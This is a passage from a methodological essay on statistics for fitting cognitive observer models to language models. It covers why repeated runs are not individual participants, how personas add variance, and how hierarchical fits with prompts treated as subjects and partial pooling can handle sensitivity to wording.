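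The permutation check supports the claim that the group results don't depend on which runs were joined into each participant. But it can't show that a joined participant is an individual. If all the runs come from one observer, swapping them between participants makes no difference, so the check should give the same result.

Doing the same to people would mean joining Anna's trials against the simplest program, Ben's against the next and Chloe's against the most sophisticated, and treating the result as one participant. If people's learning rates have a standard deviation of 0.3, the learning rates of these composite participants would have a standard deviation of about 0.17, since each is roughly an average of three people. Joining would therefore remove much of the variation between people, which is usually what researchers fit individual parameters to find.

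Permuting the runs also can't show whether one set of parameters holds across opponents. Suppose DeepSeek's learning rate is 0.2 against the simplest program and 0.6 against the most sophisticated. If every joined participant contains one run against each program, each participant's fitted learning rate will be some blend of the two, however we shuffle the runs. Fitting the opponents separately would be a more direct test, although 40 trials per run might give noisy estimates.

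Sohail and colleagues also report good to excellent parameter recovery for the winning models. This means that the fit can recover the parameters of a simulated participant who has a single set, but it doesn't establish that three joined runs share one set.

In this game, asking DeepSeek for a prediction changed its winning model in what looks like the opposite direction, from CHASE under the standard prompt to the simpler fictitious play. CHASE is an observer model that keeps revising its estimate of how many steps ahead the opponent reasons. The request didn't significantly change DeepSeek's overall score either, although the score fell less steeply as opponents became more sophisticated.

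### Separating noise from individual differences

A standard result in statistics, the law of total variance, makes it clear what repeated runs can and can't provide:

total variance = average variance within individuals + variance between individuals' averages

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) consider whether language models can replace people in studies of how useful explanations of AI decisions are. They distinguish variance within individuals, which arises because the same person doesn't always give the same answer, from variance between individuals, which arises because people differ in things like expertise and attention. They point out that repeatedly sampling one language model under one prompt measures the variability of its output, but doesn't establish that it reproduces the differences between people.

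Suppose one observer chooses "work" on 40% of trials in the long run, and we run it 50 times for 150 trials each. If its choices are independent, the share of "work" will vary between runs by chance, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If we instead test 50 people, half of whom choose "work" 30% of the time and half 50%, the average is also 40%, but the people differ in their long-run rates as well as by chance.

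| | Runs of one observer | People who differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average share of "work" | 40% | 40% |
| Standard deviation between subjects, 150 trials each | 4.0 points | 10.7 points |
| Standard deviation between subjects, 600 trials each | 2.0 points | 10.2 points |
| Standard error of the average, 50 subjects with 150 trials | 0.6 points | 1.5 points |
| Standard error of the average, 5,000 subjects with 150 trials | 0.06 points | 0.15 points |

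The standard error, which sets the width of the error bars, shrinks as we add subjects, whether they are people or runs. Adding people samples more of the population, but adding runs only measures the same observer more precisely, so the variance between individuals is still zero after 5,000 runs. Giving each subject more trials helps distinguish the two cases. Quadrupling the number of trials halves the spread between runs of one observer but hardly changes the spread between people.

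Sohail and colleagues treated runs as independent participants in their statistical tests and chose the number of runs with the kind of power analysis used for human samples. This is fine if the question is whether further runs of GPT-4.1 would also differ between the same two prompts. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that different prompts, settings or providers might not produce the same patterns.

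Treating runs as participants also affects how we should read the effect sizes. Asking GPT-4.1 for a prediction raised its payoff from 18.5 to 27.8 cents per trial, a reported difference of 6.3 standard deviations. Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect. The rise in payoff is substantial, but the effect size is so high because the standard deviation, roughly 1.5 cents, reflects only the variation between near-identical runs. A sample of people would also vary in ability and motivation, so the same rise would equal fewer standard deviations.

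Giving each run a different name doesn't guarantee that the runs will differ as individual people do. In *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024) created 24 simulated participants by combining eight surnames with "Ms.", "Mr." and "Dr.", and asked them to rate how closely pairs of words were related. They tested several GPT models up to GPT-4o and some small open models, and none adequately captured the variability between people. These models are old now, and the human group for the word ratings had only eight members, so I wouldn't rely too heavily on this result.

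### When the runs seem as varied as people

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that looks quite different. The study tested Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta released in December 2024, on a foraging game with nine locations. The reward is the location number squared, from 1 to 81 points, but higher-numbered locations also carry a greater risk of attack by a predator, which costs 10 points. Players must learn the risks from experience. One of the two predators is more dangerous than the other, and each player faces both 60 times before playing with a partner.

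Okada and colleagues began with 100 runs without a persona, at a temperature of 1, and fitted three parameters to each run's solo trials. Risk preference works like the parameter of the same name in prospect theory, and values below 1 indicate caution. The learning rate sets how much an outcome changes the estimated risk, and generalisation sets how far that change spreads to other locations.

| Parameter | Llama-3.3-70B, mean (standard deviation) | People, mean (standard deviation) |
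| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk preference | 0.65 (0.19) | 0.74 (0.33) |
| Learning rate | 0.71 (0.29) | 0.53 (0.34) |
| Generalisation | 0.46 (0.35) | 0.58 (0.38) |

The runs, all from one language model with one prompt, varied much less than the 764 people in risk preference, but almost as much in learning rate. The model therefore seemed at first to have produced nearly as wide a range of learners as the human sample.

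This doesn't necessarily conflict with the near-zero spread in the inspection game, because the two studies measured different things. The hierarchical fit estimates how much the true parameters differ after allowing for noise. Okada and colleagues fitted each run separately, so the standard deviation of their estimates includes both true differences and estimation error. The temperatures, games and language models also differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the fitting method.

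There are good reasons to suspect a lot of estimation error in the learning rate. In the equation that Okada and colleagues used, the learning rate has less effect as experience accumulates. By the 25th encounter with a predator, an outcome changes the estimated risk by only a fifth as much as the fitted rate would suggest, so the estimate of the rate depends heavily on a small number of early trials. The fitted rates also varied very widely across runs for a parameter that must lie between 0 and 1. Their standard deviation was 0.29, the same as that of numbers spread evenly over that range, although the fitted rates averaged 0.71 and so were not evenly spread themselves.

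We could use parameter recovery to estimate how much of the spread is error. We would simulate 100 players who all have a learning rate of 0.71, fit them in the same way, and see how much the estimates vary. Suppose the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.25. Subtracting the error variance from the observed variance would give a true standard deviation among the runs of √(0.29² − 0.25²), or about 0.15. If the error were the same for people, their true standard deviation would be about 0.23. The runs would then have about two-thirds of the human spread, compared with 85% before the correction. If the error were 0.29, it would account for all of the spread among the runs, leaving no real differences between them.

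Differences that survived the correction might still not be differences between individuals. Llama's prompts contained the whole history, so an unlucky attack in the third trial was still in the prompt at the hundredth. The observer model also accounts for that attack, but if its equation is slightly wrong, differences in luck will show up as differences in the fitted learning rate. We could test for this by giving several runs the same sequence of outcomes and checking whether their estimates still differ by more than the error.

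### Variety added by personas

Because the runs varied so little in risk preference, Okada and colleagues used personas to create more variety. They wrote eight short statements about risk and completed 50 solo runs with each. The average fitted risk preference ranged from 0 for the most cautious statements to 1.46 for the boldest. They kept three statements for the main experiment:

| Persona | Risk preference (95% confidence interval) | Learning rate |
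| --- | --- | --- |
| Averse | 0.33 (0.26 to 0.41) | 0.94 |
| Neutral | 0.70 (0.64 to 0.75) | 0.89 |
| Risky | 1.40 (1.34 to 1.45) | 0.45 |

The labels match the fitted behaviour better than they match the text. The "averse" statement is an instruction to prefer the highest average payoff and weigh gains and losses evenly, which should produce a risk preference near 1. The personas also changed the learning rate, although none of them mentions learning.

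Two of the dropped statements gave precise but misleading estimates. Both told the language model to prefer safety, and all 100 runs stayed at location 1 on every trial. The fit returned 0 for all three parameters, with confidence intervals from 0 to 0. The observer model starts with the assumption that location 1 is perfectly safe, so if no attack occurs there, there is no error to correct and every learning rate predicts the choices equally well. The estimates are therefore not evidence that these runs couldn't learn, and even with a thousand more runs we still wouldn't know how this persona learns.

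The main experiment had 800 runs, of which 400 had the risky persona, 200 the neutral one and 200 the averse one. Their fitted risk preferences varied more than those of the human sample, with a standard deviation of 0.50 compared with 0.35.

Most of this diversity came from differences between the personas. With the averages in the table and these group sizes, the variance between personas is about 0.21. The total variance is 0.50², or 0.25, so by the law of total variance the personas account for roughly four-fifths of it. This is approximate because the averages come from the solo runs, to which Okada and colleagues fitted a slightly simpler observer model. They chose three well-separated personas and the number of runs for each, which largely fixed the spread in advance. Among the 200 runs in which both partners had the risky persona, the standard deviation was only 0.18.

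## How does a hierarchical fit treat prompts as subjects?

More runs under one prompt can't show how the model would respond to a different wording. To find out, a researcher could write many variants of the prompt and give each one its own parameters, as a psychologist does with people. A hierarchical fit would then estimate the prior weight under each variant, the average over all variants, and the between-prompt variance, which measures how much the true prior weight differs from one variant to another after allowing for sampling noise.

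No published fit of an observer model appears to have treated prompts as subjects, so the method below is a proposal by analogy with fits to people. Existing hierarchical fits use other units, such as the runs under a fixed prompt used by Sohail and colleagues. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) estimates parameters for each type of agent and each individual agent. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) uses hierarchical fits for people and language models in the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players learn which decks of cards pay best. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) varies the framing of its prompts, but its plots show parameters averaged over the framings.

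Researchers who evaluate language models, on the other hand, often treat prompts as a random sample, but they model scores such as accuracy rather than the parameters of an observer. The proposal combines the two approaches.

### From one answer to a group of prompts

The fit starts with a single answer. Suppose the static Bayesian observer has a prior mean of 0.5 and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. For a marker at 0.8, a prior weight of 0.2 predicts an average answer of 0.74, and a prior weight of 0.3 predicts 0.71. If the language model answers 0.70, the likelihood of each weight is the height of its normal curve at 0.70. This is 5.8 for a weight of 0.2 and 7.8 for a weight of 0.3, so the answer favours 0.3.

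Suppose the next marker is at 0.2 and the answer is 0.25. The predictions are 0.26 and 0.29, and the likelihoods are 7.8 and 5.8. Multiplying the likelihoods over both trials gives about 45 for either prior weight, so the researcher needs more trials to distinguish them.

The likelihood is slightly harder to compute for the sequential observer, because its prediction depends on what came before. Schütt, Rothkegel and colleagues (2017) solved the same problem for eye movements in *Likelihood-based Parameter Estimation and Comparison of Dynamical Cognitive Models*. They computed the model's probability for each eye movement given the person's actual previous movements, then multiplied these probabilities over the whole sequence. A researcher can do the same with a language model's answers.

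The next step is to extend the likelihood to several prompts. *Combining information from multiple participants*, a textbook chapter on fitting models in psychology, explains that we can multiply the likelihoods of different participants to get a joint one, but that this leaves open how to fit them. With prompts in place of participants, the researcher has three options:

- Complete pooling uses one set of parameters for every prompt.
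- No pooling fits each prompt separately.
- Partial pooling gives each prompt its own parameters but assumes that they come from a common group distribution.

The third option is the hierarchical fit. For prompt p, it adds one line to the observer model:

prior weight of p = group mean + deviation of p

The deviations average zero, and their variance is the between-prompt variance. A prior weight has to lie between 0 and 1, so the group distribution should stay in that range too. A Beta distribution does, and Sohail and colleagues used one for several of their human parameters.

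The prior mean needs its own group distribution, and partial pooling can be especially useful for it because the prior mean affects the answers only through its product with the prior weight. If a prompt has a prior weight of 0.1 and a prior mean of 0.5, the line relating answers to stimuli has an intercept of 0.05. If noise raises the estimated intercept by 0.02, the estimated prior mean rises to 0.7. With a prior weight of 0.5, the same error would move the estimate by only 0.04. A hierarchical fit therefore relies on the group to estimate the first prompt's prior mean, which is sensible as long as the researcher doesn't report that estimate as a finding about that prompt.

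### What complete pooling does to two prompts

Suppose a language model has a prior weight of 0.1 and a prior mean of 0.5 under prompt A, and a prior weight of 0.5 and a prior mean of 0.3 under prompt B. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 under both. A researcher collects the same number of answers with each prompt, pools them and fits a single static Bayesian observer.

| Stimulus | Average answer, A | Average answer, B | Pooled average | Gap between prompts | Standard deviation of pooled answers |
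| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.051 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.058 |
| 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.086 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.121 |

The pooled averages lie on a straight line with a slope of 0.7 and an intercept of 0.1, so the fit returns a prior weight of 0.3 and a prior mean of about 0.33, which describe neither prompt. The fitted prior weight is halfway between the two true values. The fitted prior mean is closer to prompt B's because it equals the intercept divided by the prior weight, which makes prompt B, with its larger prior weight, count for more.

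The last column could also mislead the researcher, because the answers to a marker at 0.8 seem more than twice as noisy as those to a marker at 0.2, even though the noise is the same everywhere. An observer model whose noise rises with magnitude would probably score best in the comparison. Human judgements often get noisier as the quantity grows, so the researcher might conclude that the language model represents magnitudes the way people do. She could catch the mistake by plotting the answers at 0.8, which form two clumps around 0.55 and 0.77.

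In 1956, William Estes warned psychologists about drawing conclusions from averaged curves, because the average of many learning curves needn't have the shape of any one of them. If every learner jumps from ignorance to mastery in a single trial, but each on a different trial, the average rises gradually. Straight lines are an exception because their average is also a straight line, so with the static observer, it is impossible to detect a problem from the shape of the pooled curve. *Risks of Drawing Inferences about Cognitive Processes from Model Fits* (Estes and Maddox, 2005) compared the risks of fitting individual data with those of fitting averages.

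In tasks with two options, the researcher fits an S-shaped curve to the share of choices, and averaging distorts that curve. The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* describes five people of different ability whose errors all increase with difficulty at the same rate, and calls naive averaging clearly wrong in such cases. Suppose that a language model calls a line "long" above 0.4 under one prompt and above 0.6 under another, with a noise of 0.05 under both. The pooled curve rises much more gently than either prompt's curve, and its spread corresponds to a noise of about 0.11.

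Pooling can also change which model fits best. *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* (2024) describes a comparison of three models of how people parse sentences. One model fitted the group data best only because of the averaging, and another consistently fitted individuals better. *On the Dangers of Averaging Across Subjects When Using Multidimensional Scaling* reports that two standard models of similarity and identification often fit averaged data extremely well even when they fit none of the individuals.

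Differences among subjects can also be confused with differences within one subject. *Using a multinomial tree model for detecting mixtures in perceptual detection* describes an earlier study that looked for signs that people remember some items differently from others. The study had to analyse each person separately, because a group of people with different memories could have produced the same signs.

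According to *Small is beautiful*, a defence of experiments with few participants, fits to group averages of response times usually agree fairly well with the average of the individual fits, if the researcher averages the right quantities. Lee and Webb (2005), in *Modeling individual differences in cognition*, point out that averaging hides differences between people, while fitting each person separately loses the noise reduction from combining data. Partial pooling is a compromise between averaging and separate fits.

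### How partial pooling works

Suppose a researcher fits five prompts separately and gets prior weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, each with a standard error of 0.1. The estimates have a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.025. Subtracting the sampling variance of 0.1² = 0.01 leaves a between-prompt variance of 0.015, or a standard deviation of 0.12.

The researcher can now work out how far to trust each estimate:

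trust in the prompt's own estimate = between-prompt variance ÷ (between-prompt variance + sampling variance)

This gives 0.015 ÷ 0.025 = 0.6. Each estimate keeps 60% of its distance from the group mean, so an estimate of 0.5 shrinks to 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42.

| Separate estimate | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partially pooled estimate | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

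The calculation has the same form as the static Bayesian observer's, with the prompt's own estimate in place of the stimulus and the group mean in place of the prior mean. But the weight of 0.4 on the group mean comes from the analysis and does not measure any prior weight inside the language model.

The highest estimate is likely to be too high, since a prompt usually ends up at the top partly through luck. The more data a prompt has, the less luck matters. If the group mean and the between-prompt variance stayed fixed, four times as many trials for the prompt at 0.5 would reduce its standard error to 0.05, and its estimate would shrink only to about 0.47. With a quarter of the trials, the standard error would be 0.2 and the estimate would fall to about 0.35. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) reports this effect in real data. The study estimated how prone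 people are to give extreme responses, which are rare, on each of 20 cognitive tests. The estimates were more extreme in the larger of two samples because the model shrank them less.

The between-prompt variance is the weakest part of the calculation because it is estimated from only five prompts. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for the between-prompt standard deviation runs from 0 to about 0.44. With 50 prompts and the same observed variance, it would run from about 0.09 to 0.17. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) similarly concludes that, when language models grade answers, three phrasings of the grading instruction are too few to estimate the variance between phrasings precisely, and that repeating one phrasing doesn't help.

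With so few prompts, the estimated variance between prompts can easily come out as zero. If the five prior weights had been 0.22, 0.26, 0.30, 0.34 and 0.38, their variance of 0.004 would be smaller than the sampling variance. Subtracting the sampling variance would then give a negative number, which software reports as zero, and all five estimates would shrink to exactly 0.30. The true standard deviation between prompts could still be as high as 0.15. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025), a study of how language models decide on college applications, reports a variance between prompt variants of 0.00 for Mistral in one condition, compared with 0.22 between institutions. The wording may have mattered little in that condition, but the zero alone doesn't establish that it made no difference.

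A Bayesian fit handles this better than the subtraction because it averages over all plausible values of the between-prompt variance instead of fixing one. It can also share information about the variance itself, as *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) did in a joint analysis of several datasets on children's vocabulary. The fit pulled the estimated spread between children towards the typical value for datasets with few children, and left it almost unconstrained for datasets with many. A researcher who had tried 50 prompts on one language model and only 5 on another could estimate the two between-prompt variances in the same way.

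### Adding language models and runs

If the researcher tests several language models with the same prompts, the design is crossed, meaning that every language model meets every prompt. Runs are nested, because each run belongs to one combination of language model and prompt. The equation for the prior weight then has more terms:

prior weight = overall mean + language model + prompt + language model × prompt + run

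In practice the terms add up on a transformed scale that keeps the prior weight between 0 and 1. The fourth term, the interaction, allows a prompt to affect different language models differently. Suppose language model X has a prior weight of 0.2 under wording A and 0.4 under wording B, while language model Y has 0.4 under A and 0.2 under B. Both language models and both wordings then average 0.3. A fit without the interaction would find no effect of language model or wording and would treat all the variation as noise. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) leaves interactions out of its main analysis and for this reason warns against reading its leftover variance as pure noise between repeats.

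The number of terms grows quickly as factors are added. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) crosses four factors, one of which is the prompt, and has to estimate 15 components of variance. Some of them may be impossible to separate. *DEPART* (2026), a comparison of language models across languages, has only one score for each combination of language model, benchmark and language, so it leaves out the three-way interaction, which cannot be distinguished from noise. A researcher with one run per combination of language model and prompt would likewise be unable to distinguish their interaction from variation between runs.

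*A hierarchical memory architecture overcomes context limits in long-horizon multi-agent computational modeling* (2026) reports a case in which variation between runs could have been mistaken for an effect of the prompt's wording. The system fits equations that describe how a drug moves through the body and acts on it. Given the most detailed of eight prompts, it first settled on the wrong equation, but it found the right one when the researchers ran the identical prompt again.

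Researchers disagree about whether to treat language models as a random sample. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats prompts as random and language models as fixed, arguing that people choose a language model deliberately and rarely want to generalise to a population of them. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) treats the language models of seven providers as a sample from a broader population of possible ones. Messing's choice seems better for observer models, because most studies test too few language models to estimate a variance well, and readers usually want to know about each specific language model.

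Crossing language models also assumes that the same equation describes all of them, which may be false. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) fitted several models of choice between sums of money. These choice models fitted GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.2 very well when the two evaluated options one at a time, but all fitted Llama 4 Maverick poorly. A hierarchical fit would still return a loss-aversion estimate for Llama 4 Maverick, and partial pooling might pull it towards a reasonable-looking value. The researcher should therefore check the fit for each language model separately before combining them.

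### How many prompts, and how many runs?

For one language model, P prompts and R runs of each, the uncertainty about the group mean has two sources:

variance of the group mean = between-prompt variance ÷ P + run variance ÷ (P × R)

The run variance is the variance of estimates from single runs under the same prompt. If each of the five estimates above came from ten runs, a standard error of 0.1 implies a run variance of 0.10. The table shows five ways to allocate 100 runs, assuming that run variance and a between-prompt variance of 0.015.

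| Prompts | Runs of each | Standard error of the group mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 0.126 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.063 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.042 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.034 |

A researcher who ignored the prompts and treated all 100 runs as independent would report a standard error of between 0.03 and 0.035 in every case. That is about right for the last two rows, and in the first row it is too small by a factor of four. (With a single prompt, she couldn't estimate the between-prompt variance, so she would have no way of noticing.)

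Extra runs can't make up for a lack of prompts. With five prompts, even a million runs of each would leave a standard error of 0.055. Messing demonstrates the problem with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two language models gave the better response. He used a language model as the judge and computed 95% confidence intervals that ignored the choice of judge and prompt. The intervals were reasonably accurate with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the true value only 78% of the time, because the larger sample had narrowed them around the average for one particular judge and prompt.

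The last row of the table has the smallest standard error, but with one run per prompt the researcher can't separate the between-prompt variance from the run variance. Two runs per prompt are enough to separate them and lose almost no precision. More runs can make sense if prompts are expensive, since someone has to write each prompt and check that the task is unchanged, while another run takes only computing time. The best number of runs per prompt is √[(cost of a prompt ÷ cost of a run) × (run variance ÷ between-prompt variance)]. If a new prompt costs as much as 15 runs, this gives √(15 × 6.7), or about 10.

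All of this requires rough estimates of the two variances before the main experiment. Messing recommends a small pilot study, followed by what psychometricians call a decision study, which uses the variances from the pilot to predict the precision of other designs. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which measures how consistently language models recommend brands, uses the same technique to find out whether a study needs more repeats, more language models or both.

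The researcher should run the pilot on the parameter she cares about, since figures for one measure may not apply to another. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), 12 language models answered 10 creativity prompts 100 times each. Prompts explained 36% of the variance in originality but only 4% in fluency. The share of variance that prompts explain could differ just as much between the prior weight and the noise.

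### Sharing information across a hundred templates

A study with fifty prompts may not need a full experiment under each one. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced PromptEval in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*. The method estimates test scores under many prompt templates from a small fraction of the answers.

In its simplest form, PromptEval gives each template a number for how well it works and each question a number for how difficult it is. The probability of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. If a template has the value 1, the model has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for a question of difficulty 2. Each template is tested on only some of the questions, so one that happens to get harder questions will have a low raw score, but the method accounts for this. More elaborate versions also use features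 of the template's text, so that results for one template inform the estimates for similar ones.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on 15 open-source language models, including versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, with 100 templates for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They already had the full set of answers, so they could compare the estimates with the true scores. The versions of the method that used text features usually estimated the median score accurately from 200 answers, which is two per template and less than 1% of the total. These versions needed more answers to estimate the scores of the best and worst templates. For MMLU, the number of answers needed to fully evaluate two templates was enough for accurate estimates across all 100.

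A researcher fitting observer models could borrow both ideas. She wouldn't have to show every stimulus under every prompt, since the equation predicts the answer to any stimulus once its parameters are known. She could also let the expected prior weight depend on features of the prompt, such as its length, and use the group distribution only for the remaining differences. This would reduce the number of answers needed by less than it does in PromptEval, which estimates one number per template, whereas the static Bayesian observer has a prior weight, a prior mean and a noise level. Two answers per prompt determine a straight line exactly, so they can't also provide an estimate of the noise unless all prompts share the same noise level.

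Maia Polo and colleagues ranked the prompt templates for each language model and found little agreement between the rankings. A template that helped one language model often didn't help another, which is also a reason to include an interaction between language model and prompt in the fit. The language models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less sensitive to templates.

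### What population do the prompts come from?

Maia Polo and colleagues left open how to choose the set of prompts. This is a serious gap for the hierarchical fit, because a group distribution describes a population, and the researcher wrote the prompts herself instead of sampling them from one. A psychologist can, in principle, draw people at random from a city's residents, but there is no register of prompts to draw from.

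Psychologists have argued about the same problem since 1973, when Clark warned about it in experiments with words. He proposed treating words as random effects, as researchers already did with people. In a 1976 reply, Wike and Church objected that experimenters hardly ever draw their words at random, and preferred to establish generality by repeating experiments. Clark's approach has since spread, and *DEPART* describes crossed random effects as standard in research on language processing. In *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022), Tal Yarkoni extended the argument to tasks, instructions and research sites. He concluded that many published results are far less certain than their confidence intervals suggest, because the intervals account only for variation from sampling people.

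One reply, *There Is No Generalizability Crisis* (Lakens, Uygun Tunç and Tunç, 2022), argued that no one can define all the possible ways to measure a psychological concept. This applies at least as strongly to prompts, since nobody can list every way to ask where a marker is. A between-prompt variance of 0.015 therefore describes only the variance among prompts like the ones the researcher wrote. But this limit doesn't justify generalising from a single prompt, because that amounts to assuming that the between-prompt variance is zero.

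The trouble with prompts from one author is that they may all lean the same way. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure*, work this out for test scores. They split a score into the language model's true performance on a question, an effect of the phrasing, and random error:

score = true performance + effect of the phrasing + random error

They define true performance as the average over all natural phrasings, so the phrasing effects average to zero. If one person writes all the phrasings, however, their effects may be correlated and have an average of, say, +0.1. We then can't separate true performance from the average phrasing effect, because a true performance of 0.6 with an average effect of +0.1 produces the same scores as a true performance of 0.7 with an average effect of 0. In our case, if the researcher's style adds 0.1 to the prior weight under all 50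 of her prompts, the fit will return a group mean that is 0.1 too high, with a small standard error.

Jo and Wilson compared the original phrasing of benchmark questions with many reworded versions. They tested seven small open language models on eight tasks, and in 38 of the 56 model-task combinations, scores on the original phrasing differed systematically from scores on the reworded versions. The original phrasing sometimes scored higher and sometimes lower, by as much as 15 percentage points. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, both from 2025, were less sensitive, but the difference still reached 8 points on one task.

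They generate rewordings at random, using grammatical rules or a capable language model, so that the rewordings behave almost like independent draws. They then compute confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, keeping all the rewordings of a question together. This removes the original author's habits of wording but may replace them with the generator's, since a language model also has a style.

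A researcher can get a true random sample of prompts if she defines a small population herself. She might write five opening sentences, five versions of the question and four ways of presenting the stimulus, which combine into 100 prompts, and draw 50 of these at random. The group distribution would then describe a real but narrow population, and she would still have to argue that this population resembles the prompts her readers care about. Some of the prompts would also be more alike than others because they share an opening sentence or another component, so the fit should include a term for each component.

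Paraphrases come in families even without such a scheme, because writers tend to produce new ones by editing old ones. Suppose eight of ten prompts are small edits of one another and each have a prior weight of 0.2, while the other two are unrelated and each have 0.5. The plain average is 0.26, but counting each of the three families once gives 0.4. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) applies the second approach to benchmark items, grouping prompts by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) and giving each group equal weight. This would help with obvious families, but similarity of meaning is an imperfect guide, because changes that hardly affect the meaning, such as relabelling the options, can change the answers a lot.

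Families of prompts can also make the assumed shape of the group distribution wrong. If half of the prompts have prior weights near 0.1 and half near 0.5, a fit that assumes a single peak will pull both halves towards 0.3, where there are no prompts. Wiecki describes a similar problem in research on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. One study found several cognitive profiles, each including both patients and healthy people, and a classifier distinguished the patients better within a profile than in the combined data. The remedy in both cases is to allow for several groups, provided there are enough subjects to identify them.

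### Which prompts belong in the same group?

Partial pooling assumes that the prompts are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any answers, the researcher has no reason to expect a higher prior weight from one than from another. "Estimate the marker's position" and "Where on the line is the marker?" probably qualify. "Estimate the marker's position, bearing in mind that most markers are near the middle" doesn't, because it supplies a prior. Shrinking that prompt's estimated prior weight towards the others would hide the effect of the instruction.

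Messing turns this into a checklist for evaluations, in which prompt variants may count as draws from one population only if they share the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the method of scoring. He gave three language models MMLU questions with five prompt variants. Four variants produced accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and differences in wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the overall score. The fifth differed in answer format because it left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses ran too long and were cut off. If he had included this variant and marked those responses as wrong, prompts would have accounted for 70% of the variance.

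The same could easily happen with a fitted parameter. Suppose that five paraphrases give prior weights of 0.18, 0.19, 0.20, 0.21 and 0.22, and that the instruction about the middle of the line gives 0.80. The mean of all six is 0.30, which is close to none of them, and the variance is about 240 times as large as among the five paraphrases. If a researcher reported only the mean and variance, the language model's parameters would seem very unstable, even though it had responded consistently to the paraphrases and had followed a different instruction in the sixth case.

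The study of drug equations tested the two kinds of change separately. One test varied only the surface phrasing. Another varied how much information the prompts gave the system, from a complete expert brief of 1,383 characters to a 134-character instruction.

In a hierarchical fit, the researcher can include a deliberate change as a fixed effect, with its own coefficient, and keep the group distribution for paraphrases:

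prior weight = group mean + effect of the instruction + deviation of the paraphrase

To estimate both, she needs several paraphrases with the instruction and several without it. The same applies to personas, answer formats and reasoning settings. How she treats a prompt also depends on her question. *Revisiting Prompt Engineering* (2025) compares ways of prompting language models to recommend products, to find which works best. It therefore treats every prompt as a fixed effect, and users and language models as random. A researcher who wants to recommend one particular prompt should do the same, but one who wants to describe how a language model estimates positions, whatever the wording, needs the prompts to be a sample.

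## How stable are fitted parameters when the same problem is presented differently?

Rewording a prompt can change a language model's answers, the fitted parameters and which behavioural model is selected. Most of the published evidence on prompt sensitivity concerns answers. It doesn't necessarily apply to the parameters or the selected model, because any one of the three can change a lot while another stays the same.

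### Why answers and parameters can come apart

Suppose the static Bayesian observer has a prior weight of 0.2 and a prior mean of 0.5. Its average answer for a marker at 0.8 is then 0.74. If a new wording lowers the prior mean to 0.3, this answer falls to 0.70 and the answers for all other markers also fall by 0.04, but the prior weight is still 0.2. Conversely, if the prior mean is 0.5 and all the markers are close to 0.5, the average answers will be about 0.5 whatever the prior weight, so two wordings could produce prior weights of 0.1 and 0.9 with almost identical answers.

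Another complication is that a small change in a parameter can reverse a choice. Suppose an observer chooses between a sure sum and a coin flip for $100, always takes the option it values more, and doesn't distort probabilities. An observer with a risk preference of 0.60 values the coin flip at $31.50, and one with a risk preference of 0.62 values it at $32.69. If the sure sum is $32, the first observer takes the money and the second takes the coin flip. But if the sure sum is $40, every observer with a risk preference below about 0.76 takes the money, so this question can't distinguish a risk preference of 0.2 from one of 0.7.

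If two observer models have almost the same AIC, a few changed answers can change which one wins, even though the parameters of both hardly move. The same observer model can also win under every wording, but with different parameters each time. In the inspection game used by Sohail and colleagues, both the answers and the winning model changed when the prompt asked for a prediction.

### How far scores can move

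In psychometrics, parallel-forms reliability is the consistency of scores across equivalent versions of a test. Lin cites evidence that it can be very low for language models. Extra spaces, different punctuation or a new order of worked examples changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Some language models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts. In the experiment on moral choices, changing "Respond with one word only." to "Can you respond with one word only?" also altered the judgements.

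These results all concern raw answers, and 76 points is the extreme rather than a typical value. Accuracy can also drop for reasons that have little to do with the task, as when Messing's fifth prompt variant led to answers that were cut off.

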